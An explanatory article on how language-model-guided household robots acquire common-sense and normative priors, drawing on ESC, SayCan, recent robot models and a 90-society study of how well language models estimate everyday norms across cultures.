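# Cultural specificity of common-sense priors in robots guided by language models

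## How does a language model give a household robot common sense?

A household robot does chores such as cleaning, carrying, fetching and putting things away. Since about 2022, engineers have given many experimental robots a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, so that people can instruct the robot in ordinary sentences. These instructions leave out much of what the robot needs to know. Suppose someone tells a robot to "tidy the hall", which holds two pairs of shoes, an umbrella drying open on the floor, a pile of post, a school bag and a small dish with a candle stub in it. The robot has to decide which of these are out of place, where each one belongs and which to leave alone, because the instruction doesn't specify any of this.

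When an instruction leaves out details, someone who lives in the house fills them in from habit, but the robot relies on what its language model learned in training, largely from web text, much of it in English. If most of that text describes homes where shoes go in a cupboard, the robot will tend to put shoes in a cupboard, regardless of where the people in the house keep theirs.

An *embodied agent* is a real or simulated robot that perceives a physical space and acts in it. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text, and engineers often use one to plan a robot's actions. A *common-sense prior* is the set of expectations and assumptions a model has before it observes a particular home. In *SayNav*, Rajvanshi, Sikka and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same phrase for what people know about room layouts and where things usually are, for example that a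 pillow is probably on the bed and a spoon is probably in the kitchen. The *relevance prior* is the part of the common-sense prior that determines which objects, places and actions are relevant to a task, such as the shoes in the hall rather than the light switch.

An *everyday norm* is a shared, mostly unwritten judgement of how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation, for example wearing outdoor shoes in a bedroom. *Culture* means the habits, norms and expectations that a group of people share and pass on. The group may be a country, a region, a religious community or a family.

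The systems described below ran in simulated buildings, laboratories, an office kitchen and a factory. None of the tests took place in an inhabited home or compared households from different cultures. The tests provide good evidence of how a prior affects a robot's behavior, but almost none of how often it causes mistakes.

### Searching for an object

A prior is easiest to see in object search, where it can be a table of numbers. The agent has to find a toilet or a bed in an unfamiliar building, without a map. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built a system, *ESC* ("Exploration with Soft Commonsense constraints"), that does this with no training in navigation.

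ESC asks a language model which objects the goal object is likely to be near and which room to look in, with the possible answers drawn from fixed lists of objects and rooms. The model scores every answer, and the system rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. As the agent moves, a separate vision model labels the objects and rooms in each camera image and places them on a map. The map also contains *frontiers*, the borders between floor the agent has seen and space it has not, and the agent must keep choosing which one to walk to next.

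The scores enter that choice as soft rules, which the agent may break at a price. One rule favours a frontier if it lies within 1.6 metres of an object that tends to occur near the goal. Let *a* be the language model's score for the pair, *b* the vision model's confidence that the object is really there, and *y* the strength with which the agent favours the frontier, all between 0 and 1. The penalty for breaking the rule is

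penalty = max(0, *a* + *b* − *y* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the penalty falls to zero only when *y* reaches 0.6, so a strong expectation and a clear sighting together steer the agent towards that frontier. If *a* drops to 0.2 while *b* stays at 0.8, they add up to only 1, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of *y* and the rule has no effect. An opposite rule steers the agent away from frontiers near unlikely objects. Two more rules do the same for rooms, and a last one favours nearby frontiers. The agent goes to the frontier with the smallest weighted total of penalties.

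In one run, the agent had to find a toilet. It recognised that it was in a kitchen, where the language model rated a toilet unlikely, and headed for a frontier some way off. Outside the kitchen it saw a table and chairs, which are also unlikely to be near a toilet, so it skipped that area too and found the toilet elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps by running the same vision model with a simpler rule, which always sends the robot to the nearest frontier beyond a set distance. The table gives the share of successful searches in three collections of simulated interiors. MP3D and HM3D are built from scans of real buildings.

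| Guidance | MP3D | HM3D | RoboTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier, no common sense | 25.6% | 33.1% | 36.1% |
| Object scores only | 28.3% | 39.3% | 35.6% |
| Room scores only | 27.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Both | 28.7% | 39.2% | 38.1% |

Using both kinds of score gives a modest gain of between two and about six percentage points, much smaller than the headline improvement of 288% over an earlier system on MP3D. Most of that improvement, the rise from 7.4% to 25.6%, came before common sense was added, mainly from a better vision model. On RoboTHOR, using object scores alone left the agent half a percentage point worse off than using no common sense, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the more random placement of objects in that collection. The loss is too small to rely on, but it is in the direction one would expect when a home does not follow the arrangement the model assumes.

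The language model supplies only part of the prior, because engineers choose the list of rooms. ESC's list has nine entries, including a gym, a lounge and a laundry room. It has no hall, prayer room or courtyard, so the language model never rates those.

Sun, Kanezaki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Model-based Room-Object Relationships Knowledge*, took their room types from two collections of scanned buildings. One collection supplied nineteen, including a garage, a playroom and an exercise room. They asked GPT-4 how likely an object is to be in each room and how unlikely it is to be there, then subtracted the second answer from the first to get a score between −1 and 1. A chair in the dining room scored 0.85, a couch in the kitchen −0.5 and a couch on the staircase −0.95.

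Sun and colleagues used these scores to train a neural network that guides the search. The network also learned to estimate the distance to the target and the amount of unexplored space in each direction, which reduces the effect of a bad score. On average, the system beat the next-best method by 10.6% on a measure that rewards short routes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to check the room scores against. They compared the scores with the true positions of objects in the scanned buildings and found chairs and couches mostly in the high-scoring rooms, which is reassuring about the scores for those buildings. Housekeep, a simulated tidying test, uses people's own judgements of where things belong as its standard.

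A planner can also use a prior expressed in words. The SayNav system of Rajvanshi and colleagues describes the part of the house seen so far to a language model and gets back a search plan with fallbacks, such as looking for the laptop on the desk and then, if it is not there, on the bed. The language model also labels rooms by their contents, so a room with a bed is probably a bedroom. In a one-room flat, or a home where the family sleeps in the living room, that label would be wrong or at least incomplete, and the plan for searching the room would be based on it.

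### Choosing the next step

A robot tidying a hall must find the shoes, but choosing what to do with them is the larger part of the task. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) published SayCan, the first widely known method for making such choices, in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They had noticed that language models give sensible advice that a given robot cannot follow. For example, if the prompt mentions a spilled drink, a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there is none in the room.

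SayCan starts from a fixed menu of short skills, each with a description such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". It gives every skill two numbers and multiplies them:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds, given the current situation)

The first probability comes from the language model, which rates how well the skill's description continues the conversation. The second comes from the robot's own training, in which it learned how often each skill works from a given starting point. In the spilled drink example, with invented numbers, the language model rates "find a vacuum cleaner" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. No vacuum cleaner is in sight, so finding one has a 0.05 chance of success, while finding a sponge has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.03 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot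 looks for the sponge. It then adds "find a sponge" to the text, scores every skill again, and repeats this until "done" scores highest. When asked for help with a spill, the real robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person.

Ahn and colleagues tested a one-armed wheeled robot on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct series of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed the series for 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimate of what the robot could do, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

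Neither number measures whether an action is proper. During training, a skill earned a reward of 1 if at least two of three people watching a video agreed that the robot had carried out the skill as described, and 0 otherwise. Putting the candle stub from the hall in the bin is about equally easy in a house where the stub is rubbish and in one where it belongs to a small shrine. The second factor is therefore about the same in both houses, and the robot can tell them apart only through the language model's estimate of what is useful. Ahn and colleagues expected the method to inherit the language model's biases.

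In one of their examples, a person says they have just worked out and would like a drink and a snack. The robot brings water and an apple and leaves the soda and chips. Many people would approve, and the raters judged plans by whether they would achieve the instruction. But the person never mentioned health. The assumption that they wanted something healthy came from the language model, as did the choice of which snack counts as healthy.

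SayCan also handled instructions in Chinese, French and Spanish with almost no loss in the quality of its plans. This is evidence that the language model could interpret the sentences, but it doesn't show that the system adjusted to other cultures, because a request in Chinese referred to the same American-style stock of cans, chips and sponges. The basic version also handled negation poorly, as in a request for a snack that is not an apple. This weakness matters more directly in households, because many of the things people tell a helper about their home are prohibitions. Results improved when the model wrote out an explanation before choosing a skill.

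### What robots use in 2026

ESC and SayCan are now outdated. Their language models processed only text, and other programs handled vision and movement. Even so, many robots in use today have not reached that stage. Parada (2026) wrote in July, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, that most robots still run pre-programmed routines or have a person steering them remotely, for narrow and repetitive tasks.

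Google DeepMind's newer robots use one model for planning and another for movement. The planning model is Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning"). Human Progress quotes the company's description of version 1.6 as a high-level model that plans a task, detects whether it has succeeded, and calls on other programs as tools. These tools include Google Search and *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and instructions into movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented the successor to version 1.6 on July 30 and stressed video understanding and cooperation between robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the movement model of the same name on November 10.

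*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany in which the two kinds of model worked together. The ER model tracked the workflow while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot, which picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. A production line has a written order of parts, so the robot had little need to guess what people there consider proper. Domestic work is at an earlier stage. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the July release, could walk a humanoid across a room and tidy up, but was still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

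In the autumn of 2026 general-purpose models began to control robots without a specialised action model, choosing each action themselves from camera images and some context. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several arrangements on a real two-armed robot. Acting from images, Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for conventional control software. In the arrangement closest to SayCan's, where Astra used text descriptions to pick from a menu of preset motions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on the easier test. These were fixed set-ups at one company, but the gap is wide. By November language models held the first two places in Playground's index of robot control,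 ahead of every dedicated robot model (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

The most domestic of these tests, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), took place in simulation. Language models controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times in different scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking anything aside, but they did much worse at chores. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

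These results measure skill and barely test the relevance prior, because each goal names the object and its destination, such as moving the dish on the table to the dishwasher rack or the laundry on the chair to the washing machine. No model had to work out whether the clothes on the chair were dirty or had been laid out for the morning. That may soon be the harder part of the chore, since the skills are improving fast.

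The newer designs also make the prior harder to inspect. An engineer can open ESC's table and raise the score for a washing machine in the kitchen. SayCan's user can see how useful the language model rated each skill, a feature that Ahn and colleagues emphasise. A model that acts straight from images has no separate record of its expectations about the home, because it combines recognition, expectation and choice of action in one step. People can still change the text it receives, for instance by including one person's sorting rules, which TidyBot derives from a few examples. Notes like those in the Artificial Analysis test are another way to influence its behaviour, although a robot could carry notes from one home into the next.

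### Factual and normative priors

A *factual prior* is an expectation about how things are, such as which room holds the washing machine. A *normative prior* is an expectation about what is proper, such as whether shoes come off at the door. Both come from the same training text, and one model may contain both, but errors in the two have different consequences.

Suppose a robot expects the washing machine to be in the laundry room with probability 0.7, the bathroom with 0.2 and the kitchen with 0.1, and would notice it nine times out of ten if it looked in the right room. If it searches the laundry room and sees no machine, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers the laundry room's probability to about 0.19 and raises the bathroom's to 0.54 and the kitchen's to 0.27. The bathroom is now the most likely room, and the mistake led only to a short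 walk. SayNav handles the same kind of mistake without any arithmetic by falling back from the desk to the bed.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that this household regards shoes on the hall mat as clutter, and 0.2 that the mat is where they belong. It then sees shoes on the mat. This is weak evidence, because shoes lie there in both kinds of household. Say they are there 90% of the time where the mat is their place, and 60% of the time where people mean to put them away and forget. The same formula then lowers the robot's probability from 0.8 to 0.73. It would take four such sightings, on separate days, to bring it below one half, and the robot would have to leave the shoes alone in the meantime. If it put them in the cupboard every morning, it would remove the evidence that could have corrected its assumption.

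A robot's camera can show that a laundry room is empty, but its sensors can't directly detect that it has broken a social norm. If the robot breaks a norm by putting shoes away in a cupboard, it will still measure the task as successful. People's reactions can reveal the mistake, since someone may frown, object or put the shoes back. But people may be out or too polite to complain, and interpreting a polite silence correctly also requires cultural knowledge.

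The usual tests also miss this problem. ESC counts a search as successful if the agent stops near the object, with the object in view, within 500 steps. An agent looking for a phone could walk into an occupied bedroom without lowering its score, and the scanned buildings have no occupants anyway. Most safety tests for robots measure other things. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with Gemini Robotics 2.5, contains hundreds of prompts that disguise an attack as a normal request, and 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them. A model could pass that test perfectly and still throw away the candle stub when given an ordinary request like "Tidy the hall".

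The two kinds of prior are not always separate. "Shoes belong in the cupboard" can describe where this family usually keeps its shoes, which a robot could learn by watching over time, or it can state where the family thinks they should go. Often the quickest solution is for someone to tell the robot the norm. A norm stated to the robot for one home is a *household rule*. If nobody has stated a rule or named a country or culture, the robot falls back on the model's *default profile*, the norms the model expresses when given no information about whose home the robot is in.

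## Do language models know how everyday norms differ between countries?

A robot would not need to rely on its default profile if it were told which country it was in and its language model could correctly predict what people there consider proper. Researchers have tested such predictions by asking models, in text, how people in a named country would judge some ordinary behaviour, then comparing the answers with surveys of residents. These studies did not test robots or observe behaviour in homes.

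### The text that models learn from

Most large language models learn partly from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages that a non-profit of the same name has been collecting since 2008. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. It leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, where people probably talk more about their homes than on the open web.

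*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the crawl of August 2026, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of text. English was the only language on 35.9% of these pages and appeared alongside another language on a further 25.0%, so about three in five contained some English. That share has hardly changed since the start of 2019, when it was 63%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) put English at 42% of Common Crawl's pages. This figure is probably lower because the count assigns each page to a single language. The same paper put English's share of the world's speakers at 18%.

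The crawl may also have a much larger share of English than the web does. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. Common Crawl acknowledges a long-standing bias towards English and has started projects to widen its coverage. Developers then filter the crawl and mix it with other text, which can raise the share of English much further. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default*, cite English shares of about 93% in the training data for GPT-3 (2020) and 90% for Llama 2 (2023).

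The pages' countries of origin are harder to determine. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of their web address. In the crawls of early 2026, 45% of pages had addresses ending in .com or .net, which people anywhere can register, so these endings don't identify a country. European endings, such as .de or .fr, made up 30% of pages, Asian endings 9%, South American endings 3% and African endings 0.6%. North American endings made up only 1.6%, because most American sites use .com.

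The text used to train language models also tends to favor American over British English. Nayeem and Rafiei counted how often each form occurs in 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. In C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl from 2020, the American form's average share was 75% for pairs that differ in spelling and 67% for pairs of different words. American forms were also more common in five other training collections and in all 21 of the datasets they checked that developers use to refine a model after its main training. This is only weak evidence about where the writers live, because a hotel in Lisbon may write for American guests, and the British share includes much of what people write in India, Nigeria and Australia.

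For most small languages, the available text is a poor source for learning everyday norms. *FineWeb2*, a training collection built from Common Crawl, covers 1,868 language-script pairs. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that in 70% of them, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or Wikipedia. A model could learn a language's grammar from such pages and still learn almost nothing about daily habits, such as whether speakers take off their shoes at home.

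Even a country with plenty of text online may have little about its everyday norms, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. A family that takes its shoes off at the door has no reason to write about it. The habit gets mentioned when a guest walks in with shoes on, a parent complains about a teenager, or a traveller explains the custom to other travellers. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, describe the rules of everyday behaviour as largely unwritten. If so, many norms appear in the training text only when someone breaks them, argues about them or explains them to foreigners, and some hardly appear at all.

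### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

Earlier tests dealt with other kinds of cultural knowledge. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen et al., 2024) found that models did much better on questions about some cultures than about others, and that the language of the question affected how well they did. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared models' answers with national surveys of broad values. Naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to the survey results for some countries but not others. However, a country's broad values are not enough to predict whether people there think it is proper to eat on a bus.

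The Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024. It combined 15 everyday behaviours with ten situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. Participants answered in a local language and rated how appropriate each behaviour was on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on 54 ratings.

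Eriksson and colleagues used these averages to test four models. For each society and scenario, they asked a model to estimate the average rating that people from that society would give. They repeated each question five times and averaged the replies, making about 67,000 requests per model. They tested GPT-5 first and used its results to make two predictions, which they publicly registered before querying GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They predicted that the estimates would differ too little between societies and would be more accurate for behaviours that people find vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

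| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The models did well on the correlation within a society, which measures whether a model can rank the 150 scenarios from least to most acceptable in, say, Turkey. They did badly on the correlation across societies, which measures whether a model can identify where people find a given scenario more or less acceptable. Much of the ranking within a society is probably common to most societies, so a model can get it roughly right for Turkey without having learned much about Turkey.

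### Compression

*Compression* is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the surveyed averages. A value of 1 means the estimates vary as much as the surveyed norms, and a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The invented example below shows why compression has to be read together with the correlation. It compares two models that have the same compression when estimating norms about leaving outdoor shoes in the living room.

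| | Survey | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Society B | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Society C | −1.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Compression | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with survey | | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Suppose a robot carries shoes out of the living room whenever its model rates leaving them there below −1. In society C, where people object strongly, a robot using model P would leave the shoes there because the model's rating is only −0.8. An engineer who knew about the compression could fix this by raising the threshold to −0.5. The robot would then move the shoes in society C but not in A or B.

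No threshold would help model Q. At −0.5, the robot would remove the shoes in society B, where people mildly accept them, and leave them in society C. The real models resemble Q more than P. Their estimates vary less than half as much as the survey averages, and the correlations are between 0.23 and 0.33. Doubling every difference between societies would bring the spread close to the survey's, but it would also double the differences that are in the wrong direction.

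Part of the variation in the survey is chance, because a sample of 54 people never matches its society exactly. When Eriksson and colleagues removed this noise, compression rose only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. The figure depends on which societies and scenarios are tested. In a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, it ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.68 for GPT-5.

Within a single society, the models' ratings varied about 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely from scenario to scenario as the survey's did, which suggests that the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. Their ratings differed too much between behaviours and too little between societies. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies or have some that the prompts fail to bring out. If they have some, a better prompt might recover part of it.

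Research on values shows signs of the same tendency. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) tested models on six cultural dimensions and found that their profiles for all countries were similar, with scores near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

### Which differences the models miss

A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of the scenarios had correlations below 0.3. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the average correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40, which is still low.

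The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models.

Eriksson and colleagues used another survey question to find out what the easier behaviours have in common. Participants had said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The more often people chose "vulgar", the better the models estimated the differences between societies. The correlation was about 0.5 after adjusting for how much societies disagree about each scenario. The other two complaints had no comparable link with accuracy.

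Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss differences over vulgarity more openly in writing, so the training text contains more about them. This would fit the idea that models learn little about norms that nobody bothers to write down, though 15 behaviours are too few to establish it. It would also be a problem for household robots, because whether a school bag may stay in the hall, or whether it is too late in the evening to vacuum, is closer to reading a newspaper than to kissing. The survey contains no such household items, so the low correlations for ordinary behaviours are only indirect evidence that robots would have trouble in homes.

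All four models also rated the scenarios as less acceptable than the participants did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. A robot that judged its own actions by such estimates would tend to hold back where residents would not object.

### Richer countries and local languages

If the models learn mostly from text written in rich, English-speaking countries, their errors should be larger elsewhere. Eriksson and colleagues found what looks, at first sight, like this pattern. They compared each model's errors with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. They first removed the average difference between the model's ratings and each society's, so that the model's general strictness would not affect the comparison. The remaining errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77.

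Two other properties of these societies explain most of the link. More developed societies tend to have norms closer to the international average, and their ratings vary more from one scenario to the next. A model that gave every country the same typical, widely spread ratings would score well in these societies without any information specific to them. After Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, development still had a small association with lower error for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no association distinguishable from zero for the other two models. The adjustment may remove too much, because development and the spread of ratings are strongly correlated (0.71) and the data cannot fully separate them.

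The models ranked the scenarios within a society most accurately for Western societies, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, and least accurately for African ones, with 0.76 to 0.79. But when Eriksson and colleagues looked only at how each society departs from the international average, the models did best on Asia. They recovered 26% to 44% of the size of those departures in Asia, compared with 18% to 29% in the West, although the margins of error overlap for some models. The models' apparent accuracy on Western norms may therefore come partly from norms that most societies share.

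The main test used English prompts, which might have hidden what the models had learned from text in other languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's translations. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The estimates also spread out more. For Claude Opus 4.6, the compression measure on these scenarios rose from 0.41 in English to 0.82 in the local languages.

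More spread does not necessarily mean more accuracy, since a language may shift a model's ratings up or down for reasons unrelated to the country's norms. To check, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Two models' estimates followed the surveyed differences more closely when each country's own language replaced English, but the gain was about the size of its standard error, so it could be chance. The other two models showed no gain.

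Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries appeared in each model's estimates, on a scale where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones, so in effect the models did not distinguish between the two countries' everyday norms. For a household robot, the language people speak to it is therefore a poor guide to which country it is in, and even the country's name may not help it much in predicting local norms.

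Norms also change over time, and a robot's language model learns from text written in many years. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 26 of the same societies and 120 of the same scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then checked whether the estimates changed in the right direction. Always answering that people had become more permissive would have been correct for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct for 65%, and the other three models for only 46% to 52%.

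### When nobody names a country

Most instructions to a household robot will not mention a country. To measure the default profile, Eriksson and colleagues had each model rate the 150 scenarios with no society named. They then compared these ratings with the same model's earlier ratings for each of the 90 societies.

The default was closest to the model's own picture of the United States in GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to Australia, with the United States a very close second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the nearest. Eriksson and colleagues also ranked the models' pictures of all 90 societies by how close each was to the average of the rest. The United States came between 40th and 81st, so the default's closeness to it was not because the models portray it as a typical country.

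A robot with no other information may not behave as Americans expect. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' default profiles with the norms that people in the 90 societies had reported, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model. The default resembles what the model estimates Americans would answer, but those estimates contain errors, as do its estimates for other societies.

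GPT-5's default differed by only 0.11 points from its estimates for the United States and by 0.19 points from its average across all 90 societies, whereas its estimates for a named society were off by 0.87 points on average. Because the models give similar estimates for all societies, switching the default from one country to another would change a robot's judgements by much less than their existing error. The default does lean towards the United States, but this is probably not the largest source of mistakes for most households.

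Language models show a similar bias in their choice of English and in their recommendations. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models write American English unless told otherwise, and that asking for British English reduces the tendency without always removing it. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that AI assistants recommend American brands, universities and holiday destinations too often. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also favoured American options, but less strongly, which suggests that a developer's choice of data and training can reduce the effect. Neither finding concerns norms, so a robot whose model has these biases may still put shoes where local custom requires.

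The default could also become harder to change. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, language models had written or edited text on 32.8% of English-only web pages, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. They expect earlier models to increasingly influence the conventions and norms of later ones, because developers train new models on the same web. Nobody has yet shown that this has changed a model's everyday norms.

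### Can such tests be trusted?

Eriksson and colleagues cite another 2026 study they did with Karlsson, in which language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most of the human participants did. A robot in an American home may therefore start out better than a typical American at judging what Americans in general find acceptable.

The 90-society study made a similar comparison, but its results varied more. For each society, Eriksson and colleagues counted the participants whose own ratings were further from the local average than the model's estimates were. Averaged over all societies, the model was closer than 82% of participants for Claude Opus 4.6, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% for GPT-5 and 46% for GPT-5.4. The figure was above 90% in each model's best society and between 2% and 17% in its worst. The comparison favoured the models, because they tried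 to estimate the average while participants gave their own opinions. Someone with unusual views would be further from the average than the model even if they knew exactly what their neighbours thought. A robot in that person's home would also have to respect their views rather than the local average.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that much of what researchers call a model's cultural values comes from how they ask the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, sometimes reversing the order of the answers and sometimes asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

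Indirect questions gave no more stable results. Khan and colleagues had models compare job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters changed which values it appeared to prefer. In another test, they told the models to answer as people from a particular country. The difference between the models' answers and real people's was about six times the difference between people of different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to about two times, but even then, people from some other country would have been a better guide to a country's opinions on these questions than a model told to imitate it.

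Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known result from Mazeika and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. The original questions forced the model to choose between two countries. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Without that option, it again appeared to favour some countries.

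This may apply less to the 90-society study. Khan and colleagues mostly asked models for preferences, which may have no settled answer, while Eriksson and colleagues asked for a prediction that a survey can check. They also tried two variations of the prompt, one asking directly how appropriate the behaviour is in the named society and the other using a scale from 0 to 100. Across all three versions and four models, compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55. The main prompt was mistakenly missing a space before the scenario, but adding it in a repeat of part of the test made little difference. Eriksson and colleagues also registered their predictions for their two main findings in advance, as Khan and colleagues had recommended. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments were limited and say that they do not consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

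The instability reappears in single estimates. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about "university students" instead of "people", its new estimates for a typical scenario correlated at only 0.73 with the old ones across societies, and they were hardly more accurate, even when compared with the students' own answers. A finding that averages thousands of estimates can hold despite such shifts, but a robot deciding about one pair of shoes in one country would depend on a single estimate, which could change with the prompt's wording.

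The survey's samples did not represent whole populations. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28. A model might therefore know the norms of older or rural people and get no credit for it. Eriksson and colleagues reply that the survey agrees fairly well with nationally representative surveys on three values that both measured, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.85. They also found that the averages for students were almost the same as those for all participants, but since most participants were students, this is weak evidence about pensioners or farming families.

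Khan and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to the findings about the default profile. When no country is named, no survey average can count as the right answer. Eriksson and colleagues also used only one wording for this part of the test and had not preregistered a prediction about it. With a different wording, another country's profile might be closest to a model's answers, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, where only 0.01 points separated Australia from the United States.

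## Can a robot recognise and find things in homes unlike those in its data?

A robot that knows the local norms still needs to tell a shoe cupboard from a wardrobe. Recognising objects and guessing where they are depend on factual priors. These could cause fewer problems than norms because the robot can correct them by looking, but only if it recognises what it sees, and it learns to do that from pictures and recordings of other people's homes. Most of the evidence below comes from models labelling photographs, and none of these studies sent a robot to search homes in different countries.

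### Photographs and captions

VLMs learn to connect images with words largely from web photographs and their captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced photographs to their countries of origin in three English-language collections that developers commonly use for training. They chose 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, toilets, beaches and flags, and sampled up to a million captions for each. A language model picked out the place names, looked them up in a geographical database and chose a country. A second program discarded pictures that did not show the subject. On 5,000 captions that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method assigned were correct.

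The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The skew resembles the one in web text, as expected, since two of the three collections come from Common Crawl. Language makes a large difference, with South America's share rising to 26.4% in a set of Spanish captions.

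These figures are less informative about the insides of homes. In the largest English collection, 83% of kitchen captions and 85% of living-room captions named no place, compared with 37% for houses and 20% for flags. The national shares for kitchens therefore come from a small minority of the pictures, and the rest could be spread more evenly across countries, or less evenly.

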